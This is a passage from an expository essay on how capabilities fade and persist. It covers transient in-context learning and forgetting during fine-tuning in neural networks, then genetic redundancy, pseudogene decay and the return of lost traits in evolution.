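In-context learning is the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that it can appear during training and later disappear. They trained small transformers to name handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled characters and an unlabelled ninth, which was the same kind as three of the eight. A character's label never changed during training, so a network could either find the label in the examples or memorise it. To test for in-context learning, the researchers gave the characters random new labels in every input, so a network could find the right label only in the examples.

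In-context learning peaked and then faded, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same settings stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Most of the new runs lasted up to 50 million steps.

Weight decay can't have caused the fading, because in-context learning also faded in runs without it. Singh and colleagues then added L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which has the same effect as weight decay under plain gradient descent. If in-context learning were fading through neglect, the penalty should have made it fade faster. Instead, moderate penalties slowed the fading or stopped it for as long as the experiment ran, and the memorised labels faded. In-context learning faded again only under very strong penalties. It apparently needs smaller weights than memorising does, so the penalty affects memorising more.

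Two further experiments suggest that in-context learning competes with memorising. Weight decay on the layers that tend to store memorised information helped preserve in-context learning, while weight decay on the attention layers alone did not. In-context learning also faded more slowly in wider networks. When the researchers trained networks on one strategy at a time, extra width consistently helped only memorising. Width therefore probably helped in-context learning by reducing competition between the two strategies for the same space.

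In a follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) identified the strategy that competes with in-context learning in a two-layer network. It is a hybrid in which the network has memorised which label belongs to a character but can only produce that label by copying it from the prompt. Both strategies use nearly the same second layer, and the switch between them happens in the first. When the researchers froze the first layer partway through training, the network's behaviour stopped changing. Replacing the second layer with its final version barely affected the network's behaviour at any stage after the earliest.

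Part of the network that supports in-context learning therefore remains after the ability is lost. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network made little progress for a long time, but a new network given the finished second layer learned quickly. The second layer no longer helped if it came from a network that had trained for long enough on data that only the hybrid strategy could solve, because shared parts can become too specialised to do their former job.

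A simple formula describes the competition:

loss = (error of in-context learning + μ) × (error of the hybrid) + cost of running both

Here μ is the small error that remains even when in-context learning works as well as it can. In-context learning appears first because it develops faster. If μ is above zero, the hybrid eventually replaces it, but if μ is zero, in-context learning should last. The researchers suspected that the error came from having to match different drawings of the same character. When they included an exact copy of the character to be named among the examples, in-context learning did last, and a larger network with 12 layers showed no sign of losing it.

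The nearest biological parallel is antagonistic pleiotropy, since the changes that eroded in-context learning also improved performance on the training task. But in-context learning was still useful, and only slightly worse than the strategy that replaced it. It is unclear how far this applies to large language models, because natural text has many different words, most of them rare, and similar conditions delayed the fading in these experiments.

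### What predicts how much a model forgets?

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that changes in a model's answers predict forgetting much better than the distance its weights move. The work on evolution strategies also suggested that this distance is a poor guide. The paper compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers that somebody else has supplied, with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers and training strengthens those that earn a reward. On mathematics, science questions and tool use, RL improved a model with three billion weights while barely harming its other skills. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains but harmed those other skills much more.

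To look for the cause, they trained a small network to recognise clothes and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so a network could be perfect in many different ways. For each fine-tuned network they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on the digits:

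KL = Σ p₀(y) × log[p₀(y) / p(y)]

where p₀(y) is the original network's probability for answer y, p(y) is the fine-tuned network's, and the sum is averaged over many images. It is zero if fine-tuning has not changed the probabilities. KL accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71 per cent in the language models. In the small network, measures of weight change accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent.

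An example shows why RL tends to keep KL low. Suppose the original network, given an image of a 4, assigns 40 per cent probability to "4", 10 per cent to "6" and 50 per cent to odd numbers. RL strengthens the correct answers the network already gives, so the probabilities become roughly 80 per cent for "4" and 20 per cent for "6". Supervised training on data that labels every even digit "6" leads to 100 per cent for "6". Both networks always answer correctly on this image, but the second has moved much further from the original. If we swap p and p₀ in the formula, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, for the first and log 10, or 2.30, for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem about RL uses this swapped version, which predicted forgetting almost as well.

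Supervised training can also keep a model close to the original. When the researchers calculated the set of perfect answers with the lowest KL divergence from the original model and trained the small network on those, it forgot even less than under RL. They also ruled out the idea that RL preserves skills because it changes only a few weights. Many weights had stayed the same only because the number format rounded small changes away. In a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed identically.

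Studies from 2026 support parts of this account and contradict others. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned language models on school mathematics with many settings and found that safety and helpfulness both declined as KL grew. But larger models lost less, so KL isn't the only factor. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when they learned a series of tasks by RL, and much more when they learned by supervised fine-tuning.

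In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), RL again preserved more of a model's earlier skills and internal circuits, but KL alone did not fully predict the forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of how far a model's outputs had drifted. Two models drifted by almost exactly the same amount, but the one trained on its own answers kept 95 per cent of its earlier performance, while the other kept 83 per cent.

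The strongest challenge concerns the training method. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that supervised fine-tuning looks bad at preserving old skills partly because researchers choose settings that maximise the new one. In one tool-use comparison, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the gain on the new task by about one percentage point and the loss on old tasks by more than nine. With settings chosen for both learning and retention, supervised fine-tuning did about as well on science and tool use as training the model on its own answers. On bar exam questions, training on the model's own answers was still better, gaining 26.7 points on the new task and losing 5.4 on old ones, compared with 23.3 and 9.9 for supervised fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues had also tried many settings, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement.

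*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied models that learn from a teacher model and also found that the learning rate mattered most. At the same learning rate, models that trained on their own answers usually forgot slightly more. These results cast doubt on whether training on a model's own answers itself protects old skills. They don't refute the link with KL, since a low learning rate may also keep a model's answers close to the original model's.

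Joshi and colleagues noticed another pattern that may point to lost access. Most of the damage was in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code, a solution to a mathematics problem or a refusal. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense were much more stable. The researchers suggest testing the same abilities in both formats, which would help separate lost knowledge from difficulty expressing it.

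The similarity of the old and new tasks also matters. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on forgetting that depends on how much the model's answers change on the old task. Keeping its answers stable on the new task protects the old one only if the two tasks' data are similar enough. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, similarity had mixed effects. The B facts, whose answers came from the same group as the new ones, avoided the sudden collapse but were more vulnerable to the slow decline.

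RL can damage performance even on the task it trains. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model kept improving on some of its mathematics training problems but got worse at others. The share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell.

Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, protects old skills more directly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. Under supervised training, the best solution gives the old behaviour zero probability if all the examples are new, and a probability of exactly λ if a share λ of them is old. Developers who no longer have the original training data can often use text that the model generates itself. Marek and colleagues did this when training a language model with a billion weights on a language for designing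 computer chips.

Replay cannot add capacity to a model that is already full. Marek and colleagues pretrained two copies of a six-million-weight model, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000, then trained both on more Spanish while penalising changes to what they had already learned. The copy pretrained on less text improved with little damage to its English, but the other could improve only by getting worse at English. Small models trained on very large amounts of text are therefore at risk of both overwriting and passive decay.

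### Does an unpractised skill fade if training simply continues?

Very few studies follow one unpractised skill through long continued training. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) comes close. Its small language models learned from customer-service conversations over 30 simulated days, with lessons on airline and retail tasks but none on telecom tasks. In the runs where every lesson came from a successful conversation, the larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, rose from 28 to 35 per cent on airline tasks and fell from 32 to 10 per cent on telecom tasks. The smaller one stayed at 32 per cent on airline tasks and fell from 32 to 12 per cent on telecom tasks.

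The exams were small, and changes of less than about ten points could be noise, but the telecom losses are twice that. At about five lessons a day, training came to roughly 160 lessons, which left very little time for weight decay to act. Interference or lost access is more likely, but we can't tell which from exam scores. A relearning test that compares the model with one that never had the skill would help distinguish them.

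Developers who want a model's knowledge to fade with time have to build this in. *Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) describes an adapter that stores facts about a user, such as their profession or what they had for breakfast. Each part of the adapter shrinks exponentially, as an unused weight does under weight decay, but the system chooses a half-life for each fact, from about 17 days to 38 years. Models trained with standard methods for learning without forgetting never answered "Unknown" when a fact had expired. This doesn't show that the old facts were intact, because the models could have lost them and guessed wrong. Still, ordinary training gave the models no reason to treat an old fact as out of date.

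### Neglect, interference or lost access?

A model can lose a skill through neglect, interference or loss of access, and more than one of these can happen at once. A neglected skill should weaken at a similar rate whatever the model is learning, and should stop weakening if weight decay is turned off. Interference damages parts of the model that the skill needs, and the damage depends on the new task. If the model has only lost access to the skill, a little training or a small edit should bring it back.

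| Case | Most likely cause | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented people (Zheng and colleagues) | Lost access | 96 per cent accuracy after retraining on other people |
| Letter counting (Jain and colleagues) | Lost access | Removing a few weights revives the skill |
| Old facts in OLMo 2 (Palit and colleagues) | Lost access, then slow interference | Removing one direction per update restores most facts |
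| In-context learning (Singh and colleagues) | Interference from a rival strategy | It fades without weight decay, and moderate regularisation preserves it |
| English in a full model (Marek and colleagues) | Interference | The model can't improve its Spanish without losing English |
| Expiring facts about a user (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh) | Neglect, by design | Strength falls with the number of days |
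| Telecom tasks (*Learning through Discernment*) | Interference or lost access | The loss is too fast for weight decay |

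## When does redundancy protect a gene's function?

A species can lose a gene without losing the gene's function. In the large-eyed fish *Sinocyclocheilus*, for example, spare copies make up for broken vision genes.

While both copies of a duplicated gene work, a mutation that breaks one of them does no harm, so selection doesn't remove it. A fully redundant copy should therefore decay like an unused gene, even if the organism would die without the function. Once one copy has broken, selection protects the other, so the function survives but the redundancy is lost. In a small population, a gene pair with the loss-of-function rate estimated for the Cuban cavefish would lose its redundancy with a half-life of about 445,000 generations. A single unused gene would have twice that half-life, because a pair loses its redundancy when either copy breaks.

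A spare could escape this fate by taking on a new job before it breaks. Krakauer and Nowak (1999), in *Evolutionary preservation of redundant duplicated genes*, give a formula by the geneticist Bruce Walsh for the chance of this:

chance of a new function = 1 / [1 + (1 − e^(−S)) / (ρS)]

Here S is four times the population size multiplied by the advantage of the new function, and ρ is the ratio of mutations that create such a function to mutations that disable the gene. In a population of 10,000, with an advantage of 0.1 per cent and one useful mutation for every 10,000 disabling ones, a spare copy has about a 0.4 per cent chance of gaining the new function, so most spares should end up as pseudogenes.

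Yet many pairs of genes that can replace each other are ancient. In *Evolution of genetic redundancy* (1997), Martin Nowak, Maarten Boerlijst, Jonathan Cooke and John Maynard Smith worked out four ways such redundancy could persist.

### Two equal copies

Suppose that genes A and B do the same job equally well, and that only individuals with neither gene working die. Each death then removes a broken A and a broken B together, which raises the shares of working A and working B in the same proportion. Only a difference between their mutation rates, u_A and u_B, can change the ratio of the two shares:

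working A / working B = starting ratio × e^(−(u_A − u_B)t)

If two redundant genes mutate at exactly the same rate, both can persist, though chance will eventually eliminate one in any real population. If the rates differ at all, the gene that mutates more often eventually disappears. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁶ per generation and a 10 per cent difference between the genes, the exponent changes by 10⁻⁷ per generation, so the redundancy lasts about ten million generations. For an animal that breeds once a year, that is ten million years, and biologists could easily mistake the redundancy for a permanent one.

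The result depends on sexual reproduction, which keeps bringing working copies of A and B back together. In organisms that only divide, individuals with both genes working become rarer even when the two genes mutate at equal rates, because mutation can break either gene and nothing reunites the working copies.

### A weaker spare with a lower mutation rate

Two genes that do the same job can both last indefinitely if one of them, A, does it slightly better but also mutates more often than the other, B. Selection preserves A because individuals that rely on B do a little worse. But A breaks often enough that a few individuals always have to rely on B, and selection among them preserves B.

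Let s be the loss of fitness from relying on B alone. When mutation and selection balance, and both genes are still present,

share without a working B ≈ [s / (1 − s)] × [u_B / (u_A − u_B)]

If relying on B lowers fitness by 2 per cent and A mutates 10 per cent more often than B, this comes to about 20 per cent. In Nowak and colleagues' worked example, about 80 per cent of individuals also keep both genes.

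Krakauer and Nowak suggest that a better gene might come to have the higher mutation rate if its duplicate lands in a part of the genome where genes are less active. The duplicate would then make less of its product, and it might also mutate less if activity exposes a gene to mutation.

However, this protection is very weak. Selection preserves B only through individuals without a working A, who make up about (u_A − u_B)/s of the population. With u_B at 10⁻⁶ and the other numbers as before, that is five in a million. A population of 10,000 would usually contain no such individuals, so B would decay there as an ordinary spare does. The arrangement can therefore be irrelevant to most animals even though it is stable in the equations.

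### A spare with a second job

Redundancy is more robust when B has a main job of its own but can also do A's job, though less well. Most mutations that damage B also impair its main job, so selection removes them. The backup role can be lost only through mutations that leave B's main job intact, and these may be rare.

Krakauer and Nowak state that redundancy lasts if B's backup role is less easily broken than A. In the formula above, the rate of mutations that destroy only the backup role replaces u_B. If this rate is a tenth of A's mutation rate, and relying on the backup lowers fitness by 2 per cent, as before, then 99.8 per cent of individuals keep both. Nowak and colleagues report the same share in their worked case. Even in a population too small for selection to protect the backup role directly, the role would decay only a tenth as fast as an unprotected gene with A's mutation rate.

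This is pleiotropy, the involvement of one gene in several traits, which may also have preserved snake recognition in the California ground squirrels.

The second job may be when and where a gene is active rather than what it makes. Michalis Averof and Michael Akam proposed that the two copies of a duplicated gene may each keep only some of the DNA switches that turn it on. If one copy has switches α and γ, and the other has α and β, selection maintains both genes because β and γ each control something that no other switch does. The copies can replace each other only where switch α is active. A switch is shorter than a gene, so mutation hits it less often and the overlap lasts longer. The overlap can still disappear eventually, because losing α from one copy does no harm while the other still has it.

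Selection can also protect a spare if a damaged copy is worse than none. Some proteins work in clusters, and a faulty member can spoil the whole cluster. Krakauer and Nowak mention the Src family of signalling proteins, in which certain small mutations do more harm than deleting the gene. They also point out that this kind of selection would not remove a mutation that switches the spare off completely, because such a mutation makes no faulty protein.

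### Covering for accidents in development

A gene can also fail without being damaged. An embryo may happen to make too little of a protein at a critical moment, although its DNA is intact. Its offspring don't inherit the accident, but it may die of it. Let δ be the chance that a given gene fails in this way. An individual with both A and B is in trouble only if both fail, which has a chance of δ². An individual with A alone is in trouble with a chance of δ. Having B as well is therefore worth about δ, and selection maintains it in a large population if

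δ > u

Each gene must mutate less often than its partner fails, which is the same threshold as for any useful gene. If the failure rate δ is one in a thousand and the mutation rate u is one in a million, only about one copy in a thousand of each gene would be broken.

The argument also limits the number of copies. The last of n copies matters only when the other n − 1 all fail, so it is worth about δ^(n − 1). That has to exceed u, which gives

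n < 1 + ln u / ln δ

For u = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 10⁻³, the right-hand side is exactly 3. Two copies are safe, but the benefit of a third would exactly equal the loss from mutation. Nowak and colleagues' example also falls on this boundary, so the largest number of copies it suggests is borderline, and one fewer is the safer reading.

Again, the equations assume a very large population. If each gene fails in one embryo in a hundred, three copies can persist under the rule, but the third raises fitness by only one part in 10,000. In a population of a few thousand, genetic drift would largely outweigh that advantage.

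Krakauer and Nowak found that nearly all the models of lasting redundancy need the copies to differ in mutation rate, in what they do, or both. The main exception is when a spare gene protects against accidents in development. Two identical genes can both last in that case, but the spare is doing useful work in every generation.

### What it costs to hide damage

Redundancy makes mutations less harmful to the individuals that carry them, but it also lets those mutations become more common. Because the mutation load doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is, a partial backup doesn't raise the population's average fitness in the long run. If the backup itself reduces fitness, for example because making a second protein takes energy, the population is worse off.

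*Adaptive genome duplication affects patterns of molecular evolution in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2018) shows the damage building up in yeast. In populations that kept a single set of genes, harmful mutations rarely became established. An earlier study had classed only one of 116 established mutations as probably harmful. Some cells doubled their genome during the experiment, and their descendants grew well. But when the researchers made these descendants produce spores, which receive only one set of genes, many spores died or grew slowly. The second set had been hiding mutations that were harmful or lethal on their own. Each hidden mutation also left one more gene with only a single working copy, so the cell had less redundancy.

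Krakauer and Plotkin (2002), in *Redundancy, antiredundancy, and the robustness of genomes*, asked which populations should evolve redundancy. They assumed that redundancy itself lowers fitness and found that large populations should instead evolve "antiredundancy", which makes mutations more harmful. Selection in a large population is efficient enough to remove the mutants, leaving healthier individuals. In a small population, selection is too weak to do this reliably, so redundancy is more beneficial because it masks the harm.

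In *Effects of Population Size and Mutation Rate*, Elena, Wilke and colleagues (2007) tested this with computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. They let 160 populations evolve for 10,000 generations and measured how well the most common program in each withstood mutations. Programs from smaller populations tended to withstand them better, as Krakauer and Plotkin predicted, and so did programs that had evolved at higher mutation rates. However, population size had this effect partly because fitter programs were less robust. The results were the same whether or not the programs could change in length, so spare instructions were probably not essential to the robustness.

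Other work contradicts the prediction about small populations. *Moderate Amounts of Epistasis are Not Evolutionarily Stable in Small Populations* (Sydykova, LaBar and colleagues, 2020) cites recent evidence suggesting that small populations tend to end up with genomes in which further mutations are very harmful. This protects them from gradual decline because even weak selection can remove a very harmful mutation. The roundworm experiments, in which ten worms per generation were enough to prevent most of the loss of fitness, fit this explanation. Krakauer and Nowak also describe a model by Andreas Wagner in which redundancy increases only if population size times mutation rate is above 1. Below that, drift silences the spare copies.

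So we can't predict from population size alone whether a species will keep its redundant genes. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. Krakauer and Plotkin ask whether masking harm would be an advantage, whereas Wagner also models whether selection is strong enough to maintain the genes that do the masking. A small population could benefit from redundancy and still be unable to keep it.

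The argument about the burden of redundancy also assumes a simple relation between genes and traits. Saito, Ishihara and Kaneko (2013), in a paper also called *Evolution of Genetic Redundancy*, compared two versions of a mathematical model. In the simple version, every gene affects every trait in the same way, and more genes per trait lowered average fitness because harmful mutations accumulated. In the complex version, each gene has a random effect on each trait, either helpful or harmful, and more genes per trait raised fitness, probably because the population had more ways to satisfy all the traits at once. Real genomes are surely closer to the complex version, but extra genes with random effects are not spare copies in the ordinary sense, so the model doesn't show whether an exact duplicate would raise fitness.

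### Genes that only look dispensable

Researchers have built a collection of baker's yeast strains that each lack one gene, and about 80 per cent of these deletions have no obvious effect in rich laboratory medium. A gene may look dispensable in this test because another gene does its job, or because the job doesn't need doing in that medium.

Papp, Pal and Hurst (2004) tried to separate these explanations in *Metabolic network analysis of the causes and evolution of enzyme dispensability*. They used a computer model of yeast metabolism that calculates how material flows through the cell's chemical reactions and how fast the cell can grow. The model correctly predicted the effect of deleting a gene for 88 per cent of the genes studied. They then looked at why the cell could do without the dispensable genes.

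| Why the cell can do without the gene | Share of dispensable genes |
|---|---|
| The gene matters only in other conditions | 37–68% |
| A duplicate gene compensates | 15–28% |
| The cell reroutes material through other reactions | 4–17% |

Most of the genes that seemed to be spares probably weren't, because the model predicted conditions in which more than half of the genes that didn't matter in rich medium would matter. These figures cover only metabolism and depend on the model, but measurements support the same three explanations. *Large-scale 13C-flux analysis reveals mechanistic principles of metabolic network robustness* (Blank, Kuepfer and Sauer, 2005) traced labelled carbon through yeast strains. When a strain managed without a metabolic gene, either the gene had been inactive in that condition, or a duplicate or another pathway had taken over.

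In *The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008) exposed the deletion strains to chemicals and other stresses in 1,144 tests. They found that 97 per cent of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one test. Tests in rich medium alone would have missed about four fifths of these effects.

*Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) combines 14,495 screens from 531 studies. Virtually every gene had a strong effect in at least one screen, meaning a result more than three standard deviations from the most typical strain. But with so many screens, some results would be that extreme by chance. If the measurements followed a bell curve, about 0.27 per cent of them would be, or some 20 per gene in the growth screens alone. The least sensitive tenth of genes had strong effects in fewer than 0.3 per cent of screens.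 The data can't rule out that those genes are dispensable, at least under the conditions tested so far.

The median gene had a strong effect in 0.6 per cent of screens, while the most sensitive genes had one in up to 31 per cent. The odds of having no duplicate were 2.9 times as high for genes in the most sensitive tenth as for genes in the least sensitive tenth. Real backup therefore seems to hide some effects, though it explains only a minority of the dispensable genes.

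The genes yeast uses to make tryptophan, one of the building blocks of proteins, look optional in rich medium, where the cell can absorb tryptophan from its surroundings. But in the cold or under high pressure, the cell makes less of the main transporter that brings tryptophan in, and strains that can't make tryptophan stop growing. Turco and colleagues found that these strains were also sensitive to more than a thousand chemicals, many of which probably interfere with the cell's supply of tryptophan. Yeast can get tryptophan by absorbing it or making it, but the two routes fail in different circumstances.

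Deleting two genes at once can help distinguish the explanations. If each single deletion is harmless but losing both genes is harmful, each gene was compensating for the loss of the other. If a single deletion becomes harmful in a new environment, the gene's function was not needed in the original one. Both explanations can apply to the same gene.

### When the environment changes

A gene that is useful only occasionally doesn't need a spare to survive. Suppose that losing it reduces fitness by s, but only in a fraction f of generations. Its average advantage is then about f × s, so in a large population selection maintains it if

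f × s > u

If the mutation rate u is one in a million and lacking the gene lowers fitness by 10 per cent when it is needed, selection could in principle preserve the gene even if it were needed in only one generation in 100,000. If it were needed once in 1,000 generations, about 1 per cent of copies would be broken at any time. These figures assume that losing the gene brings no benefit when it isn't needed. If the loss raised fitness by 1.4 per cent, as losing the ribose genes did in *E. coli*, the gene would have to be needed in about one generation in eight for selection to preserve it.

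Duplicate genes can help an organism cope with changing conditions. *Genetic Redundancy* (Kafri, Springer and Pilpel, 2009) describes the family of yeast genes for proteins that carry glucose into the cell. The cell makes transporters that bind glucose tightly when glucose is scarce and ones that bind it loosely when there is plenty. The loose transporters can also help the cell detect that glucose is running low. They start to bring in less of it while the tight ones are still working at full capacity, and the cell can respond by making more of the tight ones. Yeast has similar arrangements for iron, copper, zinc and other metals.

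Each kind of transporter is under selection whenever the conditions it suits return, so changing conditions maintain the whole set. But if glucose became permanently plentiful, nothing would protect the transporters that are useful only when it is scarce.

Even several identical copies do surprisingly little for a function that has gone out of use altogether. If each of n copies independently stays intact with a probability of e^(−mt), the chance that at least one still works is

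1 − (1 − e^(−mt))ⁿ

For a fish vision gene with a half-life of 890,000 generations, a second copy extends the half-life of the function to about 1.6 million generations. Ten copies extend it to about 3.5 million, just under four times the half-life with one copy. Each extra copy adds less than the one before because all the copies decay at the same time.

If a changing environment helps to maintain redundancy, organisms in very stable surroundings should lose it. To test this, Mendonça, Alves and Pereira-Leal (2011), in *Loss of Genetic Redundancy in Reductive Genome Evolution*, compared 308 free-living bacteria with 69 that live in or on a host, mostly inside its cells, where conditions hardly change. The host-dwelling bacteria had on average 990 genes, compared with 3,695 in the free-living ones. They had also lost more of their duplicates than the shrinkage alone would explain, with 48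 per cent of their gene families having only one member, compared with 22 per cent in the free-living bacteria.

The team then simulated genomes that lost genes at random. At 1,000 genes, the simulated genomes had about 449 different families, or 398 if longer genes were more likely to be lost, while real host-dwelling bacteria had about 510. Simulations that favoured essential genes or tended to remove neighbouring genes together didn't match the real genomes either. Mendonça and colleagues conclude that a predictable environment weakened selection for robustness.

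That may be right, but the pattern also has a simpler explanation. Losing one of several similar genes often does little harm, while losing the last one removes the function entirely. Selection on the functions would then preserve the last member of each family and allow the others to be lost, whether or not robustness was ever an advantage. The result also fits poorly with Krakauer and Plotkin's model, in which very small populations should favour redundancy, because host-dwelling bacteria pass through such populations when they move between hosts.

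### Why some backup lasts

*Structural and Functional Characterization of a Caenorhabditis elegans Genetic Interaction Network* cites earlier findings that the ability of duplicate genes to compensate for each other is unstable in most pairs, and that natural selection stabilises it in a small fraction. Mendonça and colleagues note that duplicates with similar sequences are more likely to compensate for each other than those that have diverged. This is roughly what neutral decay predicts. In yeast, the duplicates that compensate for each other are mostly those whose functions still overlap, and the overlap shrinks as the copies age.

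But some redundancy is very old. Kafri and colleagues collected 239 pairs of yeast genes that can still compensate for each other's loss, and cite examples in which this ability has lasted for 80 to 100 million years. Chance can't plausibly explain that, so selection must have maintained both members of these pairs. Even if a yeast gene broke only a hundredth as often as a fish vision gene, and yeast went through only ten generations a year, fewer than one in 2,000 copies unprotected by selection would still work after 100 million years.

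Papp and colleagues think yeast keeps duplicate enzymes mainly because two genes can make more of an enzyme than one, and some reactions have to process a lot of material. They found that duplicates were no more common for indispensable reactions than for others, which is hard to explain if yeast keeps them as backups. *Metabolic functions of duplicate genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (2005) mentions this explanation and another, that having two genes lets the cell control the same reaction differently in different conditions.

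Kafri and colleagues favour a version of the second explanation, in which compensation for gene loss is a side effect of controlling ordinary fluctuations in protein levels. They suggest that some pairs work as a circuit in which one gene suppresses the other. If the level of the first gene's protein falls, the second gene becomes more active and makes up the difference. This benefits the cell even when both genes are intact, because protein levels fluctuate all the time. When a mutation destroys the first gene, the circuit responds as it would to an unusually large fall.

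Two genes that control muscle development in vertebrates, *MyoD* and *Myf5*, are active in separate groups of cells. When *MyoD* is broken, the cells that use *Myf5* multiply, which raises the amount of *Myf5* and largely makes up for the loss. These genes arose by duplication around the time of the first fish, and they still overlap in function.

The yeast data fit the idea for some kinds of genes but not for others. Pairs involved in signalling are generally active at different times or in different conditions, as a circuit of this kind would require. But about 16 per cent of the 239 pairs make parts of the ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, and the two genes in each of these pairs are active together. The need for large amounts of product explains these pairs better than noise control does. Kafri and colleagues admit that it is hard to separate the benefit of an overlap from the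 benefit of whatever the two genes do differently. If the overlap is only a by-product, it will last as long as those other benefits do, and a change of environment that ends them would expose the backup to decay, even if the organism might one day need it.

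## How do lost traits come back in living things?

Redundancy can delay the loss of a function, but it can't explain how a function returns once it is lost. Many biologists have doubted that complex traits return at all. In the late nineteenth century the palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued that an organism can't return, even partly, to a state its ancestors had been in. Dollo's claim still allows a lost trait to reappear as long as it isn't exactly the same as before, according to Forni, Fusco and colleagues (2026) in *Loss, persistence and reversal of phenotypic traits*. Biologists now usually take "Dollo's law" to mean something stricter, that a lineage never regains a complex trait it has lost. Jackman, Lynch and Gibert (2025), in *Challenging and redefining Dollo's law of evolution*, trace this version to G. G. Simpson in 1953.

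*Neoteny and Evolutionary Strategy* describes the law as a generalisation about probability, because separate mutations are extremely unlikely to produce the same genes, development and anatomy twice. But this reasoning assumes that evolution has to rebuild the trait from nothing. If most of the old genes still work, a few mutations may be enough to restore it.

### How long a silenced gene stays usable

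If Dollo's law holds because genes decay, they must decay quickly once selection ends. Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994), in *Dollo's Law and the Death and Resurrection of Genes*, tested this with data on how fast genes lose the information needed to make a working protein, for proteins that tolerate many mutations and proteins that tolerate few. They found that a silenced gene still has a significant chance of being reactivated after 0.5 to 6 million years. They considered reactivation impossible after more than 10 million years, unless selection maintained the gene for another function.

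The exponential decay of unused genes explains why there is such a limit. The loss-of-function rate is roughly

m = length in DNA letters × mutation rate per letter × share of mutations that disable the sequence

and the chance that the sequence still works after t generations is e^(−mt). The table applies this to three invented cases, with one mutation per 100 million letters per generation and one generation a year. Both genes are as long as the average cavefish vision gene.

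| Sequence | Share of mutations that disable it | Working after 0.5 million years | After 6 million | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant gene, 1,091 letters | 7% | 68% | 1.0% | 0.05% |
| Sensitive gene, 1,091 letters | 30% | 19% | almost none | almost none |
| Regulatory site, 10 letters | 100% | 95% | 55% | 37% |

A regulatory site is a short stretch of DNA where a protein attaches to turn a gene on or off. Because the site is so short, it rarely mutates, and a single reverse mutation can repair the damage. Forni and colleagues cite simulations in which sequences shorter than 100 letters could still be restored after tens of millions of years, while the chance of reactivating a long gene fell sharply after about one million years.

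Other estimates for whole genes are longer. Jackman and colleagues cite one of about 8 million years, with an upper limit of 16 to 24 million, based on how fast species lose spare genes after their whole genome doubles. BioNumbers' *Average time before silencing of one duplicate gene pair member in animals* gives an average of about 4 million years. A single gene should last about twice as long as a redundant pair, so 29 per cent of such genes would still work after 10 million years. Duplicates often still have some use, so these figures may overstate how long a useless gene lasts. Even at this rate, a trait that needs ten such genes would have only about four chances in a million of keeping them all that long.

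Yet some traits seem to have returned after being lost for much longer. Forni and colleagues argue that part of the machinery for making them usually persisted, because other traits used it, because the lost trait still appeared in rare conditions, or because another lineage kept it.

### Machinery that other traits keep in use

The Eurasian lynx is the only known cat, living or extinct, with a second lower molar. The ancestors of cats had this tooth, but the lineage apparently lost it before the cats diversified. Its reported frequency in Eurasian lynx ranges from 3.4 to 27 per cent.

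The lynx regained a molar in a particular place, but its ancestors had never lost the ability to make teeth. Cats have other molars, so the genes for making them hadn't been idle. Jackman and colleagues report Marshall's suggestion that the tooth returned without any silenced gene being reactivated, because a change in the activity of the genes that organise the row of molars would have been enough.

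The same explanation could account for the return of a trait lost much earlier. Guenther's marsupial frog is the only known frog with true teeth in its lower jaw. An analysis of 170 amphibian species suggested that frogs lost these teeth at least 230 million years ago and that this species regained them within the last 5 to 17 million years. Other frogs still have teeth in the upper jaw, so selection could have preserved the genes for making teeth.

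Jackman and colleagues tested how much of this machinery can be restarted in zebrafish, whose ancestors lost their mouth teeth 50 to 100 million years ago but kept teeth in the throat. They used a drug that stops the breakdown of retinoic acid, a signalling molecule, to make zebrafish embryos grow partly calcified teeth in the mouth. Earlier work had found that a zebrafish regulatory sequence could still turn on a gene in the mouth teeth of the Mexican tetra, about 50 million years after zebrafish ancestors lost their own. The sequence may have survived more because zebrafish still have throat teeth than because it is short.

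Under a proposed amendment to Dollo's law, a lost part can return if at least one similar part remains. But a similar part isn't always enough, since whales and dolphins still have front limbs and haven't regained their hind limbs. One possible reason is that different genes start the growth of the two pairs, *Tbx5* for the front limbs and *Tbx4* for the hind limbs.

A remaining trait can preserve the genes for a lost one even if the two look different. Python embryos begin to grow hind legs and then stop, because deletions have weakened the DNA switch for *Sonic hedgehog*, a gene that drives limb growth. Many of the other genes for legs also help to form the genitals. In lizards, *Tbx4* is active in both places. In snakes, one of its switches no longer works in hind limbs but still works in the genitals. Selection on reproduction has therefore protected many of the genes and switches that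 build legs.

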